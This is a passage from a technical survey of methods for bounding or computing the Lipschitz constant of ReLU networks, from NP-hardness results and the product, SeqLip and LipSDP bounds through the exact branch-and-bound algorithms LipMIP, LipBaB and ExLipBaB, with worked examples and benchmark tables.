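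The reduction starts from MAX-2SAT, so the next step is to count satisfied clauses. Replacing $2g(x)-1$ with $1-2g(x)$, or $2x-1$ with $1-2x$, moves the tents to the other quarters and so negates a variable. The maximum of two signals computes "or". Since all the tents on a quarter have the same shape, the maximum is either that tent or zero. Adding up the clauses gives a tent whose height is the number of clauses that hold. For the formula

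$$(a\lor b)\land(\lnot a\lor b)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot b),$$

the network behaves as follows:

| $x$ | $a$ | $b$ | Clauses that hold | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | false | false | 2 | 16 |
| ¼ to ½ | true | false | 2 | 16 |
| ½ to ¾ | true | true | 2 | 16 |
| ¾ to 1 | false | true | 3 | 24 |

The Lipschitz constant is 24, which is 8 times the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. With $n$ variables, the factor of 8 becomes $2^{n+1}$. The network's depth is proportional to $n$, so its size stays polynomial.

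Johan Håstad proved that approximating MAX-2SAT within any factor below 22/21 is NP-hard. The same limit holds for the Lipschitz constant of a network with one input, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 4.7% unless P = NP. The preprint then rewrites ReLU networks as the optimisation problems that some controllers solve at every time step. Computing the Lipschitz constant of such a controller can therefore be hard even if the controller has only one measured input. The computation takes polynomial time if we fix either the number of constraints or the number of variables that the controller optimises.

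The September 2026 revision by Froese and colleagues contains the stronger result that approximation within any factor is NP-hard even with one input. In their construction, the input's digits name the variables to set to true in a formula. With ten variables numbered 0 to 9, for example, the input 472 selects variables 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer finds the leading digit by adding up nine steps, one at each of 100, 200 and so on up to 900. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, and the next layer finds the 7 in the same way. The remaining layers evaluate the formula, and a final ReLU unit turns a positive result into a nonzero slope. Inputs that aren't whole numbers can produce fractional digits, but if no valid choice of variables satisfies the formula, the evaluating layers' output isn't positive for any real inputs to those layers.

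We can also divide the digits among several inputs. A list of 36 variables fits into one input with 36 digit-reading layers, six inputs with six such layers, or 36 inputs with one. This explains why dimension and depth are multiplied in the exponent $(\ell-1)d$ of the running time for listing regions. When there are about as many inputs as layers, the number of digits is proportional to $(\ell+d)^2$. Froese and colleagues use this to rule out any exponent that grows more slowly than $(\ell+d)^2$, such as $\ell+d$, for the positivity problem. Adding the final ReLU unit extends the bound to approximating the Lipschitz constant.

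### Two norms that stay easy for convex networks

For convex networks, the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ input norms avoid the W[1]-hardness that affects the norms between them. The reason is the number of directions we have to try. The dual norm of a slope vector $z$ is the largest value of $u^\top z$ over a set of directions $u$, and the size of this set depends on the norm:

| Input norm | Dual norm of the slope vector | Directions to try |
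|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | largest entry in absolute value | $2d$, one for each coordinate and sign |
| $L_\infty$ | sum of the absolute values | $2^d$, one for each combination of signs |
| $L_2$ | Euclidean length | every point of a sphere |

In a two-layer network, we can maximise $u^\top z$ in each direction $u$ as we did for the spherical net. For the earlier example with $a_1=(3,0)$, $a_2=(-2,2)$ and $a_3=(-2,-1)$, the $L_\infty$ norm gives four directions. The maximum is 5 in the direction $(-1,1)$, where $a_2$ contributes 4 and $a_3$ contributes 1, and it is 3 in each of the other directions. The $L_\infty$ constant is therefore 5.

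In deeper convex networks, the possible slope vectors and their weighted averages no longer form a zonotope, but Hertrich and Loho showed that they form the projection of a polytope described by polynomially many inequalities. A linear program can therefore maximise $u^\top z$ for each direction $u$. For the $L_1$ norm, this is the polynomial-time method of Froese and colleagues from the previous section. For the $L_\infty$ norm, the same method solves $2^d$ linear programs in time $2^d\cdot\text{poly}(N)$, which is FPT in the number of inputs. That means 1,024 linear programs for ten inputs and about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

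## Upper bounds that ignore reachability, and how loose they are

A robustness certificate stays valid when its bound on the Lipschitz constant is too large, so the best-known bounding methods can ignore the biases. The reachable activation patterns can't be determined without the biases, so these bounds must cover every pattern. The methods differ in what other information they ignore.

### The product bound

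The product bound uses only the norm of each weight matrix. To compute a norm, we can start with a random vector, multiply it by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. The vector turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. In a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, the full matrix may be too large to write down. Scaman and Virmaux avoid forming it by using automatic differentiation to compute $W^\top Wv$ as the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wv\|^2$. Stopping the iteration early gives a norm that is slightly too small, so a strict certificate needs an allowance for the error.

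The AutoLip algorithm extends the product bound to any differentiable program. It multiplies the bounds of consecutive steps and adds the bounds of steps whose outputs the program adds. For the identity function written as $2x-\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, it gives $2+1+1=4$, although the true constant is 1.

The product bound also depends on how we write the network. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $s$ and divide its outgoing weights by $s$, the network's function stays the same. Doing this to unit B in the running example $\max(0,x)-\tfrac12\max(0,-x)$ changes the product bound to

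$$\sqrt{1+s^2}\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{4s^2}} .$$

The product bound is 1.58 for $s=1$, about 1,000 for $s=1{,}000$, and 1.5 at its minimum, where $s=1/\sqrt2$. *Demystifying Lipschitz verification* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that rescaling in this way can make the product bound of essentially any ReLU network arbitrarily large. An enormous product bound may therefore reflect badly scaled weights rather than a steep function. We can search for the scaling that minimizes the bound, but even the best scaling in this example gives 1.5, while the true constant is 1.

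### Choosing patterns one layer at a time

The all-patterns bound accounts for the alignment between weight matrices, but computing it by brute force means trying every combination of patterns across all layers. A ten-layer network with 20 units in each of its nine hidden layers has $2^{180}$ combinations. Scaman and Virmaux's second algorithm, SeqLip, chooses the pattern of each hidden layer separately, which leaves $9\times2^{20}$ patterns to try, or about 9.4 million.

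To separate the layers, SeqLip writes each weight matrix as $W_i=U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top$, where $U_i$ and $V_i$ preserve lengths and $\Sigma_i$ is diagonal and contains the singular values. It then divides each inner $\Sigma_i$ into two square roots and gives one to each neighbouring hidden layer. For three layers, this gives

$$\|W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1\|\le\bigl\|\Sigma_3V_3^\top D_2U_2\Sigma_2^{1/2}\bigr\|\,\bigl\|\Sigma_2^{1/2}V_2^\top D_1U_1\Sigma_1\bigr\| .$$

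Each factor contains only one pattern, so we can maximise the factors independently. The result is at least as large as the all-patterns bound, because the patterns that maximise the two factors separately may not be the best combination. With two layers there is only one factor, so SeqLip equals the all-patterns bound.

This can improve on the product bound by a factor of about $\pi$ per hidden layer if the layers are wide and each weight matrix stretches one direction much more than any other, with these directions random. Let $u$ be the direction that comes out of one matrix and $v$ the direction that the next matrix stretches. The hidden layer between them can only keep or delete coordinates of $u$, and the result overlaps most with $v$ when the layer keeps the coordinates where $u_i$ and $v_i$ have the same sign. The products $|u_iv_i|$ add up to about $2/\pi$, and the coordinates with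 matching signs account for half of that, so the overlap is at most about $1/\pi$. A five-layer network has four hidden layers, so its bound shrinks by a factor of about 100.

The improvement was smaller for trained networks. In 2018, Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per hidden layer to reproduce a random smooth function, and approximated the true constant with a grid search.

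| Layers | Grid search | SeqLip | Product bound | SeqLip ÷ grid | Product ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 72.87 | 134.4 | 10 | 19 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130.2 | 294.6 | 20 | 45 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 | 144 | 1,126 |

For ten layers, SeqLip improves on the product bound by a factor of 7.8, whereas the calculation with random directions would give a factor of $\pi^9$, or about 30,000. Both the SeqLip and product bounds become much looser with depth, while the grid-search value changes little until the last row.

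For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux replace the exhaustive search with gradient ascent. They report an error of at most 1% wherever they could check it. However, gradient ascent can stop below the maximum, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound. On the image-recognition network AlexNet, their method gave about 5.5 million, compared with 36 million for the product bound. They did not determine whether either number is close to the true constant.

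### Replacing ReLU with an inequality

LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, analyzes all the layers together. It replaces each ReLU unit with an inequality that bounds how much the unit's output can change.

Suppose we change the network's input and a unit's preactivation changes by $\Delta z$. ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, so the unit's output changes by some amount $\Delta h$ between 0 and $\Delta z$. This is equivalent to

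$$\Delta h\,(\Delta z-\Delta h)\ge0 .$$

If the activation function instead has slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the inequality becomes $(\Delta h-\alpha\Delta z)(\beta\Delta z-\Delta h)\ge0$.

A narrower range of slopes makes this inequality more informative. Kuang and colleagues illustrate this with the difference of two units that share an activation function $\varphi$. In $\varphi(3x)-\varphi(2x)$, for example, if $\varphi$ always has slope 1, the constant is $3-2=1$. If its slope can be anywhere between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that the constant is at most 3, since the first unit may be on while the second is off. If its slope can be anywhere between $-1$ and 1, the bound rises to $3+2=5$. For ReLU without biases, the function is $\max(0,x)$, with constant 1, but biases can turn the first unit on where the second is off, which produces a slope of 3.

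In a two-layer network, $\Delta z=W_1\Delta x$, and the output changes by $W_2\Delta h$. We want to prove that $\|W_2\Delta h\|\le K\|\Delta x\|$. It is enough to find weights $\lambda_r\ge0$ for which

$$\|W_2\Delta h\|^2+2\sum_r\lambda_r\,\Delta h_r(\Delta z_r-\Delta h_r)\le K^2\|\Delta x\|^2$$

holds for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, even those that the network cannot produce. For changes that it can produce, the sum is never negative, so dropping it leaves the inequality we want.

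If $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_r$, we can write the condition as a single matrix inequality:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-K^2I & W_1^\top\Lambda\\ \Lambda W_1 & W_2^\top W_2-2\Lambda\end{pmatrix}\preceq0 ,$$

where $\preceq0$ means that the quadratic form of the matrix is never positive. Minimising $K^2$ over all nonnegative $\Lambda$ is a semidefinite program. Deeper networks need one set of weights per hidden layer and a larger matrix.

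In the running example, let the input rise by 1. The output of unit A rises by some $s$ and the output of unit B falls by some $t$, both between 0 and 1, so the network's output rises by $s+\tfrac12t$. With $\lambda_A=\tfrac32$ and $\lambda_B=\tfrac34$, the left-hand side is

$$\bigl(s+\tfrac12t\bigr)^2+3s(1-s)+\tfrac32t(1-t)=\tfrac94-2(1-s)^2+(1-s)(1-t)-\tfrac54(1-t)^2 .$$

The last three terms together are never positive, so the left-hand side is at most $\tfrac94$ and LipSDP proves a bound of 1.5.

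For two-layer networks with one output, LipSDP is the dual of the semidefinite program from the earlier section on reachable patterns, and both have the same optimal value. LipSDP's bound is therefore at most 1.2533 times the all-patterns bound for these networks.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more tightly coupled variant, which can return a false bound. It applies the slope inequality to differences between units as well:

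$$(\Delta h_1-\Delta h_2)\bigl[(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)-(\Delta h_1-\Delta h_2)\bigr]\ge0 .$$

A small network shows that this can fail. The function $\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,x-1)$ has slope 1 between $-1$ and 1. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, both preactivations rise by 1, but the first unit's output rises by 1 while the second stays at zero, so the left-hand side is $1\times(0-1)=-1$. Because both preactivations always change by the same amount, the inequality would force the two outputs to change equally. The program would therefore wrongly give a Lipschitz constant of 0. The version with one weight per unit uses only the original slope inequality and is valid.

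### The best bound without biases

If we change a layer's input from $y$ to $x$, its preactivations change by

$$(Wx+b)-(Wy+b)=W(x-y) .$$

The bias cancels, so LipSDP gives the same answer whatever the biases are. The two networks

$$\max(0,x)-\tfrac12\max(0,-x)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(0,x+1)-\tfrac12\max(0,1-x)$$

have constants 1 and 1.5, and a valid bound that doesn't depend on the biases must be at least 1.5 for both. Kuang and colleagues note that some researchers have presented this independence from the biases as a form of robustness. It does mean that one computation covers every choice of biases, but the result must then allow for the worst one.

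If we fix the weights of a ReLU network and choose the biases that make its Lipschitz constant largest, that constant equals the all-patterns bound. This is because we can choose biases that produce any given activation pattern at the input $x=0$. The first layer's preactivations there equal its biases, so we set each bias to 1 or $-1$ to match the pattern. This determines the first layer's outputs, and we can then choose the second layer's biases to give its preactivations the right signs, and so on through the network. No preactivation is zero, so the pattern holds on a small ball around the origin and is therefore reachable. It follows that no valid method that uses only the weights can give a bound below the all-patterns bound, however much computation it uses.

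In some networks, the biases make a large difference. Kuang and colleagues consider the sum of $d$ tanh units,

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\tanh(x+b_i) .$$

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and close to 0 a short distance away. If all the biases are zero, every unit is steepest at the same point and the constant is $d$. If the biases are $1,2,\dots,d$, the constant stays at about 2 however many units we add. The product bound is $d$ in both cases. It is loose in the second case because the units are steep at different inputs. The slopes are all positive, so they don't cancel as they did in the earlier examples with alternating signs.

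The sum of 100 sine units $\sin(x+b_i)$ has Lipschitz constant 100 if every bias is zero. If the biases are $\pi,2\pi,3\pi,\dots,100\pi$, neighbouring units cancel, so the sum is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is zero. The product bound is 100 in both cases, and LipSDP can't give less.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that bounds from methods like LipSDP can be polynomially loose for monotonic activation functions and infinitely loose for others. However, bounds can also be infinitely loose for ReLU, which is monotonic, as in the earlier network of 100 units with alternating signs and equal biases.

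The looseness can multiply with depth. If the same alternating sum has biases $1,2,\dots,100$, its units switch on one at a time as $x$ increases, so the slope alternates between 0 and 1 and the constant is 1. Composing three such blocks still gives a constant of at most 1. But other biases can give each block a slope of $-50$, so the all-patterns bound for the composition is $50^3=125{,}000$.

### ECLipsE and the effect of rescaling

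LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so the program becomes slow to solve for large networks. Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani introduced a faster method, ECLipsE, in 2024. It uses the same slope inequalities but chooses the weights $\Lambda_i$ one layer at a time.

The idea is to measure changes in each layer with a suitable quadratic form, so that the measured size of a change never grows from one layer to the next. At the input, we use ordinary squared length, which corresponds to the matrix $M_0=I$. In each hidden layer, we choose a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_i$ and set

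$$M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\Lambda_iW_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\Lambda_i .$$

Writing $\Delta h_i$ for the change in layer $i$'s outputs, we then have

$$\Delta h_i^\top M_i\,\Delta h_i\le\Delta h_{i-1}^\top M_{i-1}\,\Delta h_{i-1} .$$

To derive this, we start from the slope inequalities, which give $\Delta h_i^\top\Lambda_i\Delta h_i\le\Delta h_i^\top\Lambda_iW_i\Delta h_{i-1}$, and complete the square on the right. We have to choose $\Lambda_i$ so that $M_i$ stays positive definite. After the last hidden layer, we find the largest $F$ for which $M_{\ell-1}-F\,W_\ell^\top W_\ell$ is positive semidefinite. Chaining the inequalities gives $F\|\Delta f\|^2\le\|\Delta x\|^2$, so the Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sqrt F$.

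In the running example, the weights $\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac23$ give

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}8/9&2/9\\2/9&5/9\end{pmatrix},\qquad F=\tfrac49,$$

and therefore a bound of 1.5 again. In general, ECLipsE can't give a smaller bound than LipSDP, because any weights it chooses are also available to LipSDP.

A simplified version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single number per layer instead of a weight for each unit. If the activation function's slopes range from $-1$ to 1, as they do for sine, this version gives exactly the product bound. With a separate weight for each unit, LipSDP gives the product bound after the best rescaling. For ReLU, it can do better but never worse, because

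$$\Delta z^2-\Delta h^2=(\Delta z-\Delta h)^2+2\,\Delta h(\Delta z-\Delta h) .$$

The right-hand side is a square plus twice the expression that the ReLU inequality makes nonnegative. The ReLU inequality therefore implies the weaker fact that $|\Delta h|\le|\Delta z|$, which the rescaled product bound uses, so we can prove anything from the ReLU inequality that we can prove from the weaker fact.

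How much of the improvement over the product bound comes from rescaling alone? Kuang and colleagues measured this in 2026 on a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained on MNIST:

| Method | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. They also report that the gap between the rescaled product bound and the semidefinite methods nearly disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser (one that adjusts the step size for each weight). These are all upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't show how close 17.88 is to the true constant.

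In a second experiment, Kuang and colleagues tested the effect of an unreachable steep piece by initializing a similar network with a dead unit that had very large weights. After ordinary training, the product bound was about 30,061. ECLipsE's bound was much lower, but still 345 times the largest slope they could find by local search.

From such examples they conclude that, if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method ignores reachability, and that "*all* neural networks are hard to verify". Neither claim follows from NP-hardness, which only rules out a polynomial-time method that is correct for every network. A polynomial-time method can still use some information about reachability. For the earlier chain $\max(0,-1000\max(0,1000x))$, carrying lower and upper bounds through the two layers proves that the constant is 0, while LipSDP can only give a bound of at least a million.

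Their theorem about all networks attaches the steep unit described earlier to an arbitrary given network, and they say that determining whether the unit can switch on is NP-hard. But if the given network is constant, for example, evaluating it once shows whether the unit can switch on.

### Designing networks with tight bounds

We can also build or train a network so that a simple bound is close to the true constant, instead of improving the bound for a finished network. One way is to use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each has norm 1, so the product bound is 1 at any depth. If some input switches on every unit, the Jacobian there is a product of orthogonal matrices, so the true constant is also 1.

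Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. The Cayley transform starts with a matrix $B$ for which $B^\top=-B$ and computes

$$\bigl(I+\tfrac12B\bigr)\bigl(I-\tfrac12B\bigr)^{-1} ,$$

which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example, the matrix $B$ with rows $(0,-2)$ and $(2,0)$ gives a rotation by 90 degrees. The transform can't produce every orthogonal matrix, since it misses those with eigenvalue $-1$, such as a half-turn.

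Björck orthogonalisation instead adjusts an existing matrix. Its simplest version repeatedly replaces $W$ with $W\bigl(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\bigr)$, which moves each singular value towards 1. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two.

Kuang and colleagues explain why such well-conditioned matrices help by considering a network without activation functions that has to compute the identity, so that $W_\ell\cdots W_1=I$. With $W_1=\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$ and $W_2=\operatorname{diag}(0.1,1)$, the product bound is 10, even though the Lipschitz constant is 1. They prove that the product bound is 1 exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally. For the last matrix, this is because the others multiply to $W_\ell^{-1}$, so the product bound is at least $\|W_\ell\|\,\|W_\ell^{-1}\|$. This is the condition number of $W_\ell$, the ratio of its largest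 singular value to its smallest, which is 1 only when $W_\ell$ stretches all directions equally.

Many different weights can compute nearly the same function, so training may be able to find weights with a smaller product bound. Kuang and colleagues therefore add the product bound to the training objective:

$$\text{loss on the training data}+\lambda\prod_i\|W_i\| .$$

The penalty also shrinks the weights of dead units, which the loss alone leaves unchanged. In the dead-unit experiment, a small penalty reduced the product bound from about 30,061 to 219. The penalty needs a loss that requires a fixed margin between the scores of the correct label and the other labels. Otherwise, training could reduce the Lipschitz constant just by scaling down all the outputs, which changes no predicted label and makes no image harder to misclassify.

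They also propose a hidden layer that has no biases. The idea comes from rewriting a sum of shifted sine functions:

$$w_1\sin(x+b_1)+w_2\sin(x+b_2)=A\cos x+B\sin x,$$

where $A=w_1\sin b_1+w_2\sin b_2$ and $B=w_1\cos b_1+w_2\cos b_2$. If the two sine functions cancel, then $A=B=0$, and we can see this directly from the weights. With ordinary sine units, the cancellation would depend on the biases, which the product bound does not use.

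A full layer of this kind computes

$$f(x)=A\cos(Wx)+B\sin(Wx),$$

where $A$, $B$ and $W$ are now matrices and the cosine and sine apply to each entry. Because $\sin^2y+\cos^2y=1$, the constant is at most

$$K=\|(A\ \ B)\|\,\|W\| .$$

If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, the constant is also at least $K/(\sqrt2\,\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $W$. The proof uses reachability: $Wx$ can take any value when the rows are independent, so we can choose its entries as independent random angles. The squares of the sines and cosines then average ½, and the cross terms average zero. Some input must have a slope at least as large as this average implies, which gives the lower bound. For $\kappa=1$, the simple bound is at most 41% too high. Linearly independent rows require at least as many inputs as hidden units, as does a surjective first matrix for ReLU.

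Kuang and colleagues compared three kinds of network on MNIST, using local optimisation to find a lower bound on each constant:

| Network | Product bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 12.60 |
| ReLU with the penalty | 1.27 |
| Cosine and sine with the penalty | 1.21 |

The true constant lies between the two bounds, so the product bound is at most 27% too high for the penalised ReLU network. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, and the new layer adds little.

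Kuang and colleagues report that the penalty did not reduce accuracy on MNIST. They did not test it on modern architectures or harder problems, so whether it reduces accuracy there remains open. Some methods for keeping the matrices in orthogonal layers orthogonal during training also require a lot of computation.

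## Exact algorithms and the networks they can handle

An algorithm that computes the Lipschitz constant exactly has to use the biases to rule out activation patterns that no input produces. Listing every region would do this, but it spends as much time on flat regions as on steep ones. The algorithms below instead bound the slope over many patterns at once, and examine a group more closely only if it could still contain the steepest slope.

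We can follow them on a network with two inputs and three hidden units:

$$f(x)=-\max(0,-3x_1)+\max(0,-2x_1+2x_2)+\max(0,-2x_1-x_2).$$

As in the earlier three-vector example, the units add $(3,0)$, $(-2,2)$ and $(-2,-1)$ to the slope vector when they are on. The longest sum is still $(-4,1)$, so the all-patterns bound and the semidefinite bound are both $\sqrt{17}\approx4.12$. But the first unit is now on when $x_1$ is negative. The slope $(-4,1)$ therefore occurs only if $x_1\ge0$, $x_2>x_1$ and $2x_1+x_2<0$, which can't all hold. The true Euclidean constant is $\sqrt8\approx2.83$, from the slope $(-2,2)$.

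### LipMIP: the input and its slope in one program

In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis introduced LipMIP, which formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

Each hidden unit gets a 0/1 variable $a$ for its state. Suppose we know numbers $l<0<u$ such that the unit's preactivation $z$ stays between $l$ and $u$ for all admissible inputs. In the form that Tsay gives, four inequalities then make $h$ equal to $\max(0,z)$:

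$$h\ge z,\qquad h\ge0,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a),\qquad h\le ua .$$

If $a=1$, the first and third give $h=z$, and the second requires $z\ge0$. If $a=0$, the second and fourth give $h=0$, and the first requires $z\le0$. The inequality left over holds automatically because of $l$ and $u$. (Jordan and Dimakis encode the state separately, and their printed inequalities have $l$ and $u$ in the wrong places. For $z$ between $-1$ and 2, they would exclude $z=2$.)

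A second set of constraints computes the slope, working backwards from the output. Let $g$ be the slope of the network's output with respect to a unit's output $h$. The slope with respect to the preactivation $z$ is then $p=ag$, which is $g$ if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A product of two variables isn't linear, but if $g$ lies between known numbers $L$ and $U$, we can replace it with

$$p\ge g-U(1-a),\qquad p\le g-L(1-a),\qquad La\le p\le Ua .$$

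The values of $g$ in the last hidden layer are the output weights. Multiplying the vector of $p$ values in layer $i$ by $W_i^\top$ gives the $g$ values one layer down or, when $i=1$, the slope vector at the input, $s=W_1^\top p_1$.

Both sets of constraints use the same variables $a$. Without the first set, the program would compute the all-patterns bound. In the example, the input $(1,2)$ has preactivations $-3$, 2 and $-4$, so $a=(0,1,0)$. The output weights are $(-1,1,1)$, which gives $p=(0,1,0)$ and $s=(-2,2)$.

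For the $L_\infty$ input norm, the program maximises $\sum_j|s_j|$, and for the $L_1$ norm it maximises the largest $|s_j|$. The ReLU inequalities can also encode the absolute values, with extra 0/1 variables, because $|s|=\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)$. The larger of two numbers $s$ and $t$ is $s+\max(0,t-s)$, so encoding it takes one more 0/1 variable. The example's $L_\infty$ constant is 4, while the all-patterns bound for that norm is 5.

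The solver first lets every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the program into an ordinary linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The solver then picks an $a$ with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one copy of the program and to 1 in another, and bounds each copy the same way. It can drop a copy if no input satisfies its constraints, or if its bound is no larger than a slope the solver has already found.

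Carrying intervals forward through the network, as described earlier, gives $l$ and $u$, and carrying intervals backward gives $L$ and $U$. At the input, the backward intervals bound every entry of the slope vector, so the largest norm they allow is an upper bound on the constant that is quick to compute. Jordan and Dimakis point out that this is the earlier method FastLip.

### A quadratic program for the Euclidean norm

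The Euclidean norm involves squares, which these linear constraints can't express. Sbihi and colleagues therefore allow quadratic expressions in both the objective and the constraints. Instead of calculating the slope backwards, they follow a small step $y_0$ forwards. Writing $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication and $\sigma_i$ for the pattern of hidden layer $i$, their program is

$$\begin{aligned}
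\text{maximise}\quad &\|y_\ell\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad &h_i=\sigma_i\odot(W_ih_{i-1}+b_i),\\
&(\sigma_i-\tfrac12)\odot(W_ih_{i-1}+b_i)\ge\varepsilon,\\
&y_1=W_1y_0,\qquad y_{i+1}=W_{i+1}(\sigma_i\odot y_i),\qquad \|y_0\|^2\le1 .
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints ensure that the input $h_0=x$ produces the pattern. The last line sends a step of length at most 1 through the affine piece with that pattern. In the example, one solution is $x=(1,2)$ with $y_0=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The first layer turns the step into $(3,4,1)/\sqrt2$, the pattern keeps only the middle entry, and the output changes by $4/\sqrt2\approx2.83$.

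The program is correct without the bounds $l$ and $u$, and the admissible inputs can form a ball or a box. As before, the margin $\varepsilon$ determines whether the answer is a lower or an upper bound. However, maximising a squared length is not a convex problem, so solvers still have to branch, and they usually need finite bounds on the variables to handle the products. The 2024 note gives the formulation but no running times. In an abstract for a talk that October, Sbihi, Couellan and Jan (2024) announced experiments comparing the formulation with other methods.

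### LipBaB: splitting the input space

LipBaB, a 2021 algorithm by Bhowmick and colleagues, does its own branch and bound instead of using a mixed-integer solver. It divides the input space into regions and uses linear programs only to check whether a region is empty.

To bound the norm of the Jacobian over a region, LipBaB assigns each unit a slope of 1 if it is on throughout the region, 0 if it is off throughout, and the interval from 0 to 1 if it is undecided. It multiplies these slopes with the weight matrices using interval arithmetic, which gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. Taking the largest absolute value in each range gives a matrix $U$. The norm of $U$ is an upper bound on the norm of every Jacobian in the region, because enlarging the entries of a nonnegative matrix never makes its norm smaller.

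When the example's input region is all of space, every unit starts undecided. The first entry of the slope vector lies between $-4$ and 3 and the second between $-1$ and 2, so no slope vector is longer than $(4,2)$, which has length 4.47. LipBaB then repeatedly takes the region with the largest bound and splits it according to the state of one undecided unit.

| | Region | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Bound | Next step |
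|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all inputs | ? | ? | ? | 4.47 | split on unit 1 |
| 2 | $x_1>0$ | off | ? | ? | 4.47 | split on unit 2 |
| 3 | $x_1<0$ | on | ? | ? | 3.61 | split on unit 2, after region 2 |
| 4 | $x_1>0,\ x_2>x_1$ | off | on | off | 2.83 | none, exact slope |
| 5 | $x_1>0,\ x_2<x_1$ | off | off | ? | 2.24 | none, below 2.83 |
| 6 | $x_1<0,\ x_2>x_1$ | on | on | ? | 2.24 | none, below 2.83 |
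| 7 | $x_1<0,\ x_2<x_1$ | on | off | on | 1.41 | none, exact slope |

In region 4, both inputs are positive, so unit 3 can't be on. LipBaB checks this with a linear program and records the unit as off, which excludes the unreachable slope of 4.12. All the unit states in the region are now known, so 2.83 is the slope of an actual piece and therefore a lower bound on the constant. Regions 5 and 6 still have an undecided unit, but no slope inside them can exceed 2.24. After LipBaB splits region 3, no remaining bound exceeds 2.83, so the search ends.

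The network has six activation regions, and the search calculated the exact slope of only two of them. Bhowmick and colleagues prove that for a network with $p$ regions, LipBaB creates at most $2p-1$ subproblems, or 11 here. The bound holds because LipBaB splits a region only when both halves contain inputs. In the worst case, it therefore takes about as much work as listing every region.

In deeper networks, LipBaB always splits on a unit in the earliest layer that still has undecided units, so that each split adds just one linear inequality.

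The example has no biases, so if the emptiness check used non-strict inequalities, the origin would satisfy them for every pattern. LipBaB uses strict inequalities, but its linear-programming solver has a tolerance of $10^{-7}$. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that in rare cases the solver may accept an empty region, and the reported constant can then be too large.

### ExLipBaB: other activation functions

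*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, February 2026) extends LipBaB from ReLU to any continuous piecewise-linear activation function. LipBaB could already compute global constants and use any $L_p$ norm. ExLipBaB also allows one norm on the input and another on the output, as long as we can compute the corresponding matrix norm.

One of the new activation functions is MaxMin, which sorts preactivations in pairs, with the larger first. Its slope matrix either keeps a pair's order or swaps it, which preserves Euclidean length, so MaxMin is popular in networks whose layers must all have norm 1. A pair is undecided if both orders occur within the region, and each of the four entries in its slope matrix is then bounded by the interval [0, 1]. ExLipBaB resolves the pair by splitting the region along the hyperplane where the two preactivations are equal.

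Splittgerber also starts the search with a lower bound from sampled slopes. For a small ReLU network, sampling five million grid points took 2.65 seconds and gave a lower bound of 1.677, close to the exact constant of 1.74. The search then stored far fewer regions but needed just as many steps, because the algorithm has to split every region whose upper bound exceeds the true constant, however good the lower bound is.

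As a check, Splittgerber ran ExLipBaB on the four networks from the LipBaB paper. The constants agreed to more than ten decimal places for all three norms that Bhowmick and colleagues used.

### Measured limits

The table gives running times for ReLU networks. Layer sizes start with the number of inputs and end with the number of outputs. The last two columns give the ratio of an easily computed upper bound to the exact constant, averaged over many runs for LipMIP.

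| Method | Layer sizes | Admissible inputs | Time | Interval bound ÷ exact | Product bound ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 784, 20, 20, 20, 2 | $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 | 69 s | 1.63 | 3.13 |
| LipBaB | 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | box of side 0.1 | 79 s | 7.18 | not reported |
| ExLipBaB | 9, 16, 16, 1 | all of space | 21 s | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| ExLipBaB | 11, 12, 12, 1 | all of space | 37 s | 2.75 | 3.37 |
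| ExLipBaB | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | all of space | 10.9 hours | 1.93 | 2.86 |
| ExLipBaB | 11, 24, 24, 1 | all of space | unfinished after 12 hours | – | – |

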